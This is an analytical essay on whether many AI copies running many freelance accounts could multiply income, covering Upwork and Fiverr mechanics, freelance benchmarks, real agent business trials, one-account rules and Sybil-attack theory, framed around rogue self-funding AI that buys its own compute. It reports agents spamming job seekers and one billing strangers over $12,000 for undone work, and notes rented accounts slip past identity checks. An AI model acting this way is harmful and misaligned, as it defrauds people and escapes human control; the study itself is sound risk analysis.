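# Running Many Freelance Accounts at Once: Multi-Account Detection and the Limits on AI Labor Income

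## The argument that many accounts multiply income

Clients use online freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr to buy work like a logo, a translation or a repaired web page, usually from sellers they have never met. Sellers work through accounts, and platforms generally allow each person only one. Multi-account detection is the set of methods a platform uses to work out that the same person, group or program is behind several accounts.

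AI changes this old problem because many copies of a model can run at once. If one copy can earn money through one account, a thousand copies with a thousand accounts might seem able to earn a thousand times as much. AI risk researchers care about the potential income because an AI could use it to pay for its own computers. Whether income scales with the number of accounts depends mostly on how the marketplaces operate.

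### How a freelance sale works

A seller on Upwork starts with a profile, a public page of skills and past jobs. Clients post jobs, and sellers send proposals. According to Upwork's *About Connects*, sellers pay for each proposal in tokens called Connects, which cost $0.15 each. The number of Connects required varies with the size of the project and the demand for it. Some new sellers must buy Connects or join a membership plan before they can send any proposals, even in answer to an invitation.

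When the client picks a seller, the two enter an hourly or fixed-price contract. A fixed-price job uses escrow. The client pays in advance into a holding account, which Upwork now calls "project funds", and the seller gets the money only after delivering. According to Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work*, the client has 14 days after the seller submits the work to approve it, request changes or ask for a refund. If the client does nothing, the money goes to the seller automatically. The seller can withdraw it after a five-day security hold, which guards against fraud and reversed card payments. Before any withdrawal, Upwork requires tax information and a payout method.

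Upwork charges both sellers and clients. It takes 0 to 15 percent of the seller's earnings, at a rate the seller sees before the contract starts, and charges clients on its free plan up to 7.99 percent on top of the price. On a $500 job with a 10 percent seller fee, the price and the client's marketplace fee can come to about $540. The seller receives $450, up to 19 days after submitting the work if the client asks for no changes.

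The client then gives one to five stars and a comment. Neither side sees the other's review until both have written one or 14 days have passed, according to Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract*. Every day, Upwork calculates a Job Success Score from the seller's contract history. A score of 90 percent or more counts as excellent, and a seller below 79 percent may struggle to win new projects. If several clients are unhappy, Upwork blocks the seller from new proposals and contracts, as its *How we use client feedback to maintain marketplace quality* explains. This history is tied to the account, so a new account starts with none of it, however good the work is.

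On Fiverr, clients mostly approach sellers. The seller publishes a listing, called a "Gig", and waits for orders. Sellers can answer briefs that clients post, but they cannot otherwise message a new client first. After delivery, the client has three days to accept the work or ask for revisions. If the client does neither, the order completes automatically. The money becomes available 14 days after completion, or seven days for some higher-status sellers.

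### Models, copies, accounts and operators

Four terms are easy to confuse here. A *model* is a trained AI system, in practice a very large file of numbers (its weights). A *copy* is one running instance of a model, which can work at the same time as other copies. An *account* is a registered seller identity on a platform, with its own login, reviews and payout details. The *operator* is whoever actually controls an account, whether a person, a group or an AI.

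The number of accounts does not have to match the number of copies. Thirty copies could do the work that a design studio sells through a single account, and one copy could manage three accounts. An *account farm* is a large set of accounts that one operator runs under different names, however many copies do the work. The multiplication argument usually assumes one account per copy, but an operator needs extra accounts only because each account can handle a limited amount of work.

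An AI agent can copy itself with or without the model it runs on. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions such as browsing or running code. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about AI agents that spread by copying themselves, describes copying without the model. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, about 50 kilobytes of text distinguishes one agent from another. Such an agent can put its text files on a rented server, start the program there and keep buying access to the model from whichever company hosts it, but that company can cut it off. Copying the model too would remove this dependence, but the essay puts the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model at roughly a terabyte, and the copy would need its own powerful hardware to run them.

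### Why an AI outside human control would want an income

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), working at METR, an organization that tests AI models for hazardous abilities, gave an early definition of the danger that is still used. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, they called it autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", use the money to get more computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a strategy fails. Their concern was the number of copies that could result. Anyone estimating the possible harm from such a system has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years. In results that are now out of date, the agents they tested, which ran on GPT-4 and an early Claude, finished only the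 easiest of twelve tasks and often failed even to open an email account.

The money side has since acquired an explicit threshold. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study AI systems that could sustain themselves without a human sponsor, and they count an agent as self-funding when, over some period,

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + the cost of failures and retries.

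Any surplus above that line can buy another copy, which can earn in turn. If each copy's monthly surplus is enough to start one more, and every new copy does as well as the last, one copy becomes 1,024 in ten months. This growth depends mostly on the assumption that new copies do as well as earlier ones.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument that a thousand accounts bring a thousand incomes has five premises.

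1. **One copy earns more than it costs.** Its sales must cover the platform's fee, the bidding and the rejected work as well as the computing.
2. **Further copies are cheap.** The thousandth copy must cost about as little to start and run as the first.
3. **Each copy can get an account.** Qu and colleagues describe accounts that require an identity as a choke point: an agent may have money and still depend on one. They expect agents to receive payments in cryptocurrency wallets, which need only a cryptographic key. A platform that requires tax details before it pays out is asking for something a key cannot supply.
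4. **The accounts last long enough to pay.** A new account has to get through its ramp-up, the months before it wins paid work regularly, and then survive long enough to repay them.
5. **The incomes add up.** Account number 1,000 must find clients of its own. If it takes them from the other 999, the operator gains nothing.

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on each of these assumptions. An account brings in $1,000 of contracts a month. The platform takes $100, bidding costs $100, and running the copy costs $300, which leaves $500. A thousand such accounts would net $500,000 a month. The table changes one assumption at a time.

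| Premise that fails | What changes | Result for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $500,000 a month |
| 1. One copy earns more than it costs | Each copy costs $900 a month to run | Loss of $100,000 a month |
| 2. Further copies are cheap | The first copy costs $300 a month, every later one $800 | $500 a month |
| 3. Each copy can get an account | Only 20 accounts open, and the operator shuts down the idle copies | $10,000 a month |
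| 4. The accounts last long enough to pay | Three months of bidding and computing without a sale, two normal months, then a ban | Loss of $200,000 over five months |
| 5. The incomes add up | Clients offer only $100,000 a month of suitable work in total | Loss of $310,000 a month |

In the last case, the operator would do better to close 900 accounts. The remaining 100 could share the same work and net $50,000 a month, and adding more accounts would not increase that amount.

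Real failures are more likely to be partial, and partial failures compound. If half of the thousand copies get accounts and half of those accounts last through their ramp-up, 250 copies are left to earn, and the operator has still paid for the 250 accounts that opened and then failed.

Premise 4 is also easy to confuse with a condition for keeping copies running on servers. Qu and colleagues argue that a family of agents persists when new instances appear faster than anyone takes old ones down. But a banned account loses its reviews, so an operator could replace every lost copy within the hour and the family would survive, yet earn very little because the new accounts would have no reviews.

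### A scenario and a skeptic

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* gives the most vivid version of the multiplication idea, though it is speculative. It branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier story about fast AI progress. A developer releases the weights of a capable model in 2026, and people send out copies of it, often with some starting money and instructions to earn more. Governments react too slowly. By November 2026, about 100,000 "rogue" instances are running, and 70 percent of them concentrate on making money, legally or illegally. Some pay the people who launched them, while others earn only to buy more copies of themselves. By early 2027, there are about a million rogue instances.

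The figure of 100,000 instances is the scenario's own forecast, not a count of real agents. The entry for November sorts the instances by goal (20 percent do cyberwarfare, for example) but does not give an income for any of them. It gives two reasons why the money-makers would dominate: many start with funds from a human, and an agent that cares only about money can put more of its effort into growth. These are reasonable grounds for expecting money-makers to spread fastest if earning were possible, but they don't show how much each one could earn once 70,000 of them were looking for work. In the discussion below the post, the expected ceiling is a few million instances because the model would be so large, but that is a limit on hardware, not on the number of paying customers.

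A forum critic doubts a similar prediction about self-replicating AI on economic grounds. Hosting a large open model such as Kimi K3 yourself is expensive, and difficult enough that people who manage it become briefly well known for it. A rogue AI would have to compete for the same machines against companies and governments with far more money. The critic also notes that anyone can rent a strong model today, and articles promising "passive income with AI" are everywhere, yet we do not see crowds of people living on it. The critic's explanation is that income depends on being better than your rivals, who have the same tools. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could have made its owner rich in 2011, but a business that relied on it now would lose to everyone with a newer model. When another participant replied that models will become cheaper to run, the critic answered that the relative gap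 is what matters.

The objection about hosting seems to me weaker than the one about competition if it is aimed at all copies, because it applies only to copies that include their own model weights. A copy made of 50 kilobytes of text pays to use a model hosted by someone else. The objection about competition applies to both kinds of copy.

*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents will be able to compete on price, since they can work for much less than a human. But an AI seller's closest competitor is a person using the same model, or a client who uses the model directly instead of hiring a freelancer. The essay also reports that many attempts at self-funding currently fail and some succeed, and that hype makes the successes hard to verify.

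The comparison with passive income is incomplete, though, because a person also needs a business to be worth their time, and many would not bother with one that clears $40 a month. A copy has no rent to pay. If it earns $40 more than its computing bill, it has met the break-even condition, so it might keep running in markets too thin to interest people.

Qu and colleagues defend self-funding agents in much this way. They accept that costs may exceed revenue in the near term, but reply that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow kind of task, or some of the time. This is a sound defense of premise 1, that one copy can earn more than it costs. But it makes premise 5 harder to believe, because a niche small enough for competitors to ignore may have room for one seller and not for a thousand. To the objection that platforms and governments will stop such agents, they reply that central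 control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is a strong argument that a self-funding AI could exist, but it also weakens the case for a thousandfold income, which depends on prevalence.

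## What one AI seller earns and how much one account can carry

Whether one copy earns more than it costs, the first of the five premises, comes down to a subtraction. For one account over one month,

net income = jobs won × price − refunds − platform fee − bidding costs − cost of running the model.

A seller wins a job when the client signs the contract, before anyone knows whether the work will be good. If the client rejects the result, the client gets the money back, but the seller has already paid for the bid and the computing. Some of the computing earns nothing because the copy uses it to read job posts and write proposals that lose to other sellers.

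### A month in numbers

In a hypothetical month on Upwork, an AI seller sends 100 proposals at ten Connects each and wins eight jobs at $200 each. Two of the eight clients reject the work and get refunds, and Upwork takes 10 percent of what the other six pay. The seller also pays for the AI model, which companies price by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that model at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If a job takes two million tokens of reading and 200,000 of writing, the model costs the seller $30. Reading a job post and writing a proposal might cost 25 cents.

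| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Eight jobs at $200 | $1,600 |
| Two refunds | −$400 |
| Platform fee, 10 percent of $1,200 | −$120 |
| 100 proposals at $1.50 | −$150 |
| Model use for 100 proposals and eight jobs | −$265 |
| **Net income** | **$665** |

The price of a Connect and the token prices are real, and the fee is within Upwork's range. The number of Connects per proposal, the eight wins and the token counts are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If model use cost $150 per job instead of $30, the seller would lose $295 that month. If the seller won two jobs instead of eight, and both clients were happy, it would net $125.

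The seller in this example breaks even if clients accept about 29 percent of the work, but the account would be in trouble long before acceptance fell that low. Upwork's Job Success Score depends on more than the share of satisfied clients, but if the two were equal, six satisfied clients out of eight would give a score of 75 percent, below the 79 percent mark where new work may get harder to win. So an AI seller can make a profit this month and have very little work a few months later. To stay in business, it probably has to satisfy eight or nine clients in ten, so it needs to find enough jobs at which it succeeds that often.

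### How often AI work is good enough to sell

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score different models. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the broadest one for freelance work, the *Remote Labor Index*. They recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work. After filtering these and adding a few projects from elsewhere, they had 240, including floor plans, 3D models, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The projects cost a median of $200 and took a professional a median of 11.5 hours; the means were $633 and 28.9 hours. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

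In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported the newest scores in July 2026, with 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both companies have since released stronger models, so today's best rate is probably higher. Part of the rise came from a better setup, in which each agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized the work until it found no more problems or the budget ran out.

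That budget was $30 per project in the earlier tests and $50 in the new ones, except for Fable 5, which was allowed $150, according to the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Suppose a seller used Fable 5 and took on such projects at random. At a success rate of 15.8 percent and an average price of $633, each attempt would bring in about $100, or $90 after a 10 percent fee. The seller would lose money if the average attempt cost more than $90, even before paying for bids. Most attempts stayed under the $150 cap, so the seller might narrowly avoid a loss, but about 84 of every 100 clients would be unhappy.

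A real seller would choose its jobs, but it could not choose them by length alone. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate did not fall as jobs took professionals longer. The models still cannot transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, yet they finish in minutes some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours.

The seller also can't rely on checking its own work before delivery. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The judge accepted 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's work, while human evaluators accepted 8.3 percent. If a seller used it to decide what to send, at least 55 of every 100 deliveries would disappoint the client, even if the judge never rejected good work. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this happens. The agent delivered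 an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the accompanying 3D model was a malformed block, which a client would notice immediately on opening the file.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Upwork's researchers, tested AI agents on easier work. It used 322 jobs already completed on Upwork, all simple, clearly specified and fixed-price. Expert freelancers broke each job into 5 to 20 criteria and graded the agents' work by hand. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion the experts had marked as critical or important. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40 percent of the jobs on the first try, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 completed about 20 percent each. After one round of expert comments and a second try, the totals rose to 51 percent for Claude, 32 percent for Gemini and 34 percent for GPT-5.

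All three models are more than a year old, so these levels are out of date. The differences between kinds of work may have lasted better. Claude completed 68 percent of the web and software jobs but only 21 percent of the administrative ones, such as data entry. The gain from feedback also matters because clients on Upwork and Fiverr can ask for changes before they accept the work, though they are unlikely to check it criterion by criterion, as the experts did. Yi and colleagues also caution that work can pass their criteria without satisfying a client, who may care about taste, polish and communication.

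Their paper includes a small model of when a buyer should pay for the extra round of human feedback. A method that succeeds with probability *s* on a task worth *V* and costs *c* has an expected value of *sV* − *c*. Feedback is therefore worth buying only when

*V* > (extra cost) ÷ (extra probability of success).

Expert feedback raised Claude's success rate by 11.5 percentage points. If that feedback costs $20, the buyer does better with the AI alone on jobs worth less than about $174. By this reasoning, an AI seller working without people is best suited to small jobs. However, a $1.50 bid takes a larger share of the income from a $40 job than from a $400 one.

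Coding looks like the best candidate for premise 1. The best-known benchmark of freelance coding is OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, which contains more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork that paid $1 million in total. In some tasks, the model fixes a bug or builds a feature, and automated tests check the result. In others, it chooses between technical proposals, as a manager would. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarizes the first scores, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2 percent of the coding tasks and 44.9 percent of the managerial ones, notionally earning $403,000. That model is long obsolete, and OpenAI left SWE-Lancer out of the benchmark tables for GPT-6 Astra.

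A smaller test gives a better idea of how well models code now. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran models three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92 percent, with a median time of 5.4 minutes. The runs cost $75 in total, or about $1.20 each. If real clients posted jobs this clear and this easy to check, the seller could meet Upwork's standard and pay almost nothing for the model.

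Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on ordinary office work from its own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65 percent, meaning they did about two-thirds of what the graders looked for. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A freelance client who receives a website that is only two-thirds complete may well ask for a full refund.

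### Why a benchmark's dollars are not income

Some of these benchmarks report results in dollars, which makes them easy to mistake for earnings. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, Manus "earned" $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues calculated the $1,720 by adding up what professionals had charged for the projects Manus completed, without subtracting the cost of the failures. If an agent had used the full $30 on each of 240 projects, the model bill would have been $7,200. Manus also succeeded mostly on cheaper work. The 2.5 percent of projects it completed made up only 1.2 percent of the total value.

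The larger omission is everything that happens before and after the work. In a benchmark, the AI doesn't have to win the job against 30 other proposals. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking with the client, and Yi and colleagues kept only jobs whose posts gave enough information to do the work. On a real platform, part of the skill is finding out what a vague client wants. Benchmarks also have no clients who dispute the result or let the 14-day review period run out. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point about the Remote Labor Index and two related benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole digital job.

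SWE-Lancer's $403,000 is also a flawed measure of income because it includes credit for choosing the best proposal. Clients on Upwork make that choice themselves when they hire.

### AI sellers with real customers

Several trials in 2026 did require an agent to find customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent called Saul took over a small iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. The app went from 61 users to 66 and made no new revenue. Saul's cash fell by $99.50, but Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447. The difference is presumably the bill for the model. Saul made some improvements to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

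Bottleneck Labs then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they made nothing, while using about $2,800 of computing and spending another $360. Almost all of them chose to stay idle for most of the trial. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, and then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices.

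The most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, produced some sales. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses at the end of November 2026 and ran them for 77 hours. Under the rules described in Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account and a way to take card payments. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

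All 15 businesses lost money. They made 12 sales, 11 of them Claude's, and took in $698, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Claude's businesses lost an average of $203 each. The two that sold most, Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk, made four sales each and lost $177 and $134. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but won the contest because it lost only $89 per business. It had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

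These results count against premise 1, but not decisively. A person's new shop would often have lost money after three days too, and that is too short a time to get reviews or repeat customers. None of the agents sold through a freelance platform, where sellers need less advertising because clients arrive with a job and a budget. In every trial, though, the agents had far more trouble finding customers than making things.

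### The cost of another copy

Premise 2, that further copies are cheap, holds up better. If the model is rented by the token, the thousandth copy costs the same per token as the first. A new copy needs no training and uses no tokens while completely idle. Prices for a given quality of work are also falling quickly. On the Rails tasks, Kryukov and Petrov paid $146 for 63 runs with Fable 5 and $75 with Fable 5.1, which succeeded in one more run.

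But a copy can be expensive if it works aimlessly. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial each used about $400 of computing in three days, even though they were asleep most of the time. At that rate, each would use $4,000 a month. Saul read 320.7 million tokens in a day. An agent typically rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and Saul took more than a thousand steps. At GPT-6 Astra's standard rate, reading that many tokens would cost about $3,200, although a discount for text the model has recently read would greatly reduce the cost. The made-up seller at the start of this section spends only $265 a month on computing, so it has to waste far less than the agents in these trials did.

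The operator can copy a skilled seller but not that seller's reviews, so every further account has its own ramp-up to pay for.

### What limits a single account

A human freelancer with too many orders runs out of hours, but an AI seller can start another copy, and it may not need to. At 5.4 minutes per task, one copy of Fable 5.1 could finish more than 260 Rails tasks in a day. Under the formula, net income depends on the number of jobs, not the number of accounts. If the seller in the example won 100 jobs a month through its one account, at the same rates and prices, it would net about $8,300. Spreading those jobs across twelve or thirteen accounts, at about eight jobs each, would not increase that income. A second account adds capacity only if something other than labor limits the first.

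Hourly contracts put the firmest limit on an account's earnings, because the client is buying a person's time. Clients won't believe a freelancer who logs more than about 60 hours a week. At $30 an hour, 50 hours a week comes to roughly $6,500 a month, however many copies do the work. Working faster also reduces the pay for each job, because a copy that finishes a ten-hour job in ten minutes can bill for only ten minutes without committing fraud. An AI seller would therefore do better with fixed-price jobs.

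On some platforms, a limit on open orders could cap how many orders one account can handle. Suppose a platform allowed a seller ten open orders and counted an order as open until the client accepted it. A client who never responds would take up a place for three days under Fiverr's rules and 14 days under Upwork's. If no client responded, the seller could complete 100 orders a month under Fiverr's rules and about 21 under Upwork's, even if AI copies delivered every order within an hour.

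Bidding limits an account more gradually. In the example, a won job is worth about $105 on average after the platform fee, model costs and occasional refunds, and a proposal costs $1.75 including computing. The seller should keep bidding as long as its chance of winning is at least one in 60. It will answer the most suitable posts first, so its chances fall as it works down the list. A second account does not make the list longer, and if both accounts bid on the same job, the operator pays twice to reach one client.

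Some clients want to talk before they hire. Many copies of an AI can answer text messages at once, but one named freelancer can only be on one call at a time. If each client wants half an hour, an eight-hour day fits 16 calls. The person on the call also has to know what the copies have been doing.

An account is also limited by what one person could plausibly produce. Mazeika and colleagues recruited experienced freelancers who had, on average, completed 89 jobs and earned $23,364 in their entire time on Upwork. An account that completed 100 jobs a month would pass that number of jobs in its first month. This might be innocent, since some jobs take minutes, but a client or platform employee who saw one designer finish forty logos before noon would have reason to look more closely. The limit comes from the claim to be one human, so a seller who openly used AI would have less to explain.

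Upwork now openly supports some of this. In August 2026, it announced a connection through which a freelancer's AI agent can find suitable jobs, draft proposals, pass on client messages and submit finished work, all through one authenticated account. One client who uses the connection says he has to confirm every action that changes anything. If the same check applies to sellers, it would barely slow a single busy account. At the rates in the example, 100 jobs a month take 1,250 proposals, so a person would need to confirm about 45 actions a day, which would take under an hour at a minute each. A thousand accounts of the original size would need about 3,600 confirmations a day, which would take 60 hours at the same rate.

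For fixed-price work, a shortage of capacity is rarely a good reason to open a second account. The better reasons have to do with how the platform treats accounts. Several profiles can take up more places in the search results, a new profile starts without the old one's bad reviews, and an operator who expects a ban may want a spare.

### Agencies and team seats

An agency profile lets a seller openly offer more work than one person could do. The client hires a business, and several people work under its name, so their logged hours can add up and two of them can take calls at the same time. Delivering forty logos before noon looks ordinary if the agency has enough designers. Team seats are extra logins that let colleagues help run the same business, for example by answering messages or sending bids. They reduce the account manager's workload but don't give the business another person's hours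 to sell.

For fixed-price work, an agency also has an advantage over duplicate accounts because all its reviews are on one page. If 90 of 100 clients leave good reviews, the agency has all 90, while ten separate accounts would have about nine each, and each would have had to win its first clients with no reviews. But copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way, so one kind of job that they all do badly could lower the score the whole agency depends on.

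Both arrangements are for people, so an AI with no human behind it has no one to list as staff. Each platform's rules determine how much of a member's work an AI agent may do. A five-person agency that adds fifty copies of an AI agent can deliver much more fixed-price work, but it can still log only five people's hours. A person or company that wants to sell more AI work will usually do better with one good agency than with several duplicate accounts.

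## One account per person: the rule, its reasons and its hard cases

Upwork, Fiverr and Amazon Mechanical Turk each allow one account per person, with narrow exceptions. As written, these rules mean that premise 3 (that each copy can get an account) fails at the second copy. But the platforms wrote the rules about people, and how they apply to work done by an AI isn't always clear. In some arrangements, many copies could work through many accounts without clearly breaking the rules.

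### What the rules allow

Upwork tells users to think of the rule as "one Upwork account for life". Under one login, a person can have a freelancer profile, an agency and several client profiles. Someone who closed an account years ago or has forgotten the password has to recover the old account instead of opening a new one.

Upwork lists three exceptions to the rule, and a user has to contact customer support with documents to get any of them. They cover freelancers who pay taxes in more than one country, people whose client or agency requires an account with its own email domain, and people who hire for an employer with the same requirement. Wanting to sell more work does not qualify a freelancer for a second account. A person who opens a second account by accident should close one, because using both can lead to suspension.

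Fiverr's *Community Standards* allow each person one account for both buying and selling. The only exception is for a seller who also has a seat in a Team Account. The standards forbid opening more accounts for reasons such as gaining a competitive advantage or getting around an earlier suspension. Fiverr can permanently suspend all the accounts involved.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, people earn small sums for short tasks such as answering surveys. The site closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing workers can continue. Under its *Participation Agreement*, each worker's account depends on an Amazon customer account, and nobody may register with more than one customer account.

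The penalty depends partly on what the worker seems to have been doing. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *MTurk Worker Tips* (2019), the usual offender is someone who stopped using the site, came back later and signed up again. The company keeps that person's most active account and closes the others. But if it concludes that someone is creating numerous accounts to manipulate the site, it may close all of them without warning, so an account farm could lose all its income from the site at once.

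### Duplicate, shared, rented and bought accounts

An operator can end up with more than one account in several ways, and not all of them involve registering twice.

| Kind of account | Who registered it | Who works through it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | An operator who already has an account | The same operator |
| Shared | A real person | That person and at least one other |
| Rented | A real person, who still owns it and takes a payment | Someone else |
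| Bought | A real person, who has given it up | The buyer |

Upwork forbids users to share, sell, trade or transfer an account, or to let anyone else log in and "work or communicate" for them. It warns that lending an identity can support criminal activity, and it reports possible crimes to the police. Fiverr forbids offers to buy or sell accounts, and it doesn't let people use their own details to create a profile for someone else. Amazon Mechanical Turk also bans account sharing, though in 2019 it said it would start with a warning.

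Rented accounts are the hardest of these cases to judge by simply counting accounts per person. If an operator rents 50 accounts from 50 people, each account has a different, real owner, so a platform that only compared names with identity documents would find nothing wrong. A bought account also comes with reviews, so the buyer doesn't have to build a reputation, and the client hires a stranger based on someone else's record.

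### Why one party can pose as many

The standard argument about false identities comes from computer science. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) considered peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers cooperate with no one in charge. Such a system might store a file on five machines so that one faulty or hostile machine can do no harm. This protection fails if a single attacker is pretending to be all five. The name comes from *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

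Suppose a participant in such a system can see only the messages that others send, and must work out whether two identities belong to separate parties. Douceur goes through the methods it could try.

1. **Test each identity.** The participant can give every identity a task that uses up something scarce, such as computing power. If the weakest honest machine can just finish one task in time, an attacker with ρ times as much power can finish about ρ tasks, and so pass as ρ parties. The test works only if nobody has much more power than anybody else.
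2. **Test them all at the same moment.** If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can do the first task today and the second tomorrow. The number of false identities then has no limit.
3. **Ask for references.** The participant might accept a newcomer if *q* identities it already trusts will vouch for it. But an attacker who gets *q* false identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.
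4. **Pool the tests.** Honest participants could share the testing and vouch for whoever passes. Unless they all test at the same moment, even a weak attacker can pass one test at a time with different participants, collect *q* references for one false identity, and then start on the next.

Every method therefore requires either nearly equal resources or close coordination among all the honest participants, which Douceur considers unrealistic in a large system. The alternative is a central authority that certifies identities.

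A freelance platform avoids the worst of this result because it has a central authority that can refuse to open an account. But it still has to find out whether two applicants are different people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive for a large system, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. Platforms mostly rely on government-issued documents, and these identity checks at sign-up are a separate barrier from the one-account rule.

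Douceur's first step also helps explain what AI changes. Human limits used to give platforms a crude test of this kind. One person can do roughly one person's work, so someone with 50 freelance accounts could not keep them all busy without hiring help. In Douceur's terms, ρ was close to 1 for everyone. For an operator running a thousand AI copies, it is closer to a thousand. Skill tests and written interviews lose their value as evidence of separate people for the same reason, even if every account has to take them at the same moment. The platform then depends more on documents and on traces that connect accounts.

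### Why free names hurt honest newcomers

Douceur was concerned with many identities used at once, while *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) is about people who use one name after another. It examines what happens to trust when anyone can drop a bad reputation and come back under a new name.

In the model, a large number of players repeatedly meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Some players leave and new ones arrive. Everyone can see what a player has done under their current name, but players can take a new name for free. Suppose, for example, that two cooperators get 1 point each and two cheats get 0. If one player cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1.

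Trust is easy to maintain when names are permanent. Players refuse to cooperate with anyone who has cheated, so a cheater gains 1 extra point once and then loses far more. This punishment stops working when players can change names freely. A cheater can return as a newcomer and, if people treat newcomers well, get 2 points every round while honest players get 1, so soon nobody has a reason to be honest.

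Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues". Players with a good record cooperate with each other but take advantage of newcomers, who have to put up with it for a round before others accept them. A player who cheats gains 1 point but then has to start again under a new name. In the next round it meets an established player and gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2 points, so cheating leaves it worse off overall.

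Dues also fall on honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them from cheats with new names. If nobody ever made a mistake, everyone could trust newcomers until somebody cheated, and become suspicious only then. But in a large population, a few players will cheat by accident or out of malice in almost every round, so the suspicion would hardly ever lift. Friedman and Resnick proved that when mistakes have even a small probability, no stable arrangement gets much more cooperation than the one with dues.

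They discuss two solutions. One is an entry fee, which makes a new name expensive, so people can trust newcomers, but it also keeps out honest players who expect to earn little. The other is a free name that nobody can replace. A trusted party would give each person exactly one, using encryption so that the name could stay anonymous. Upwork's account for life is close to this second idea, without the anonymity. The same idea explains why closing an old account does not entitle anyone to a new one. Otherwise, a seller could shed bad reviews by closing one account and opening another, as the cheats in the model do.

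Upwork's first reason for the rule is that people could use a second account to avoid or hide poor feedback. It also mentions misrepresenting experience and getting around its rules on contracts, payments and reviews. Amazon Mechanical Turk's reason is closer to Douceur's. A researcher who wants one answer each from 500 people gets invalid data if one worker answers 20 times.

Parallel accounts weaken the deterrent in a way the simple model leaves out. A seller with one account who cheats a client has to go through the newcomer stage again before earning normally, while a seller with two established accounts can cheat through one and immediately carry on with the other. The seller with two accounts also had to go through the newcomer stage twice, but finished both times before being punished.

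The model is about honesty, but clients also hesitate over new sellers because they don't know whether the work will be good. So even perfect enforcement of the one-account rule would not make it easy for new accounts to find work. But weak enforcement makes it harder for honest ones, because each successful account farm gives clients more reason to distrust sellers with no reviews.

### From banned bots to connected agents

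An AI also needs permission to operate an account, and platforms differ in what they allow. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows workers to use scripts to search for and preview tasks, within limits, but not to complete them, because customers are paying for human judgment. A worker who breaks this rule can lose the account and the money in it.

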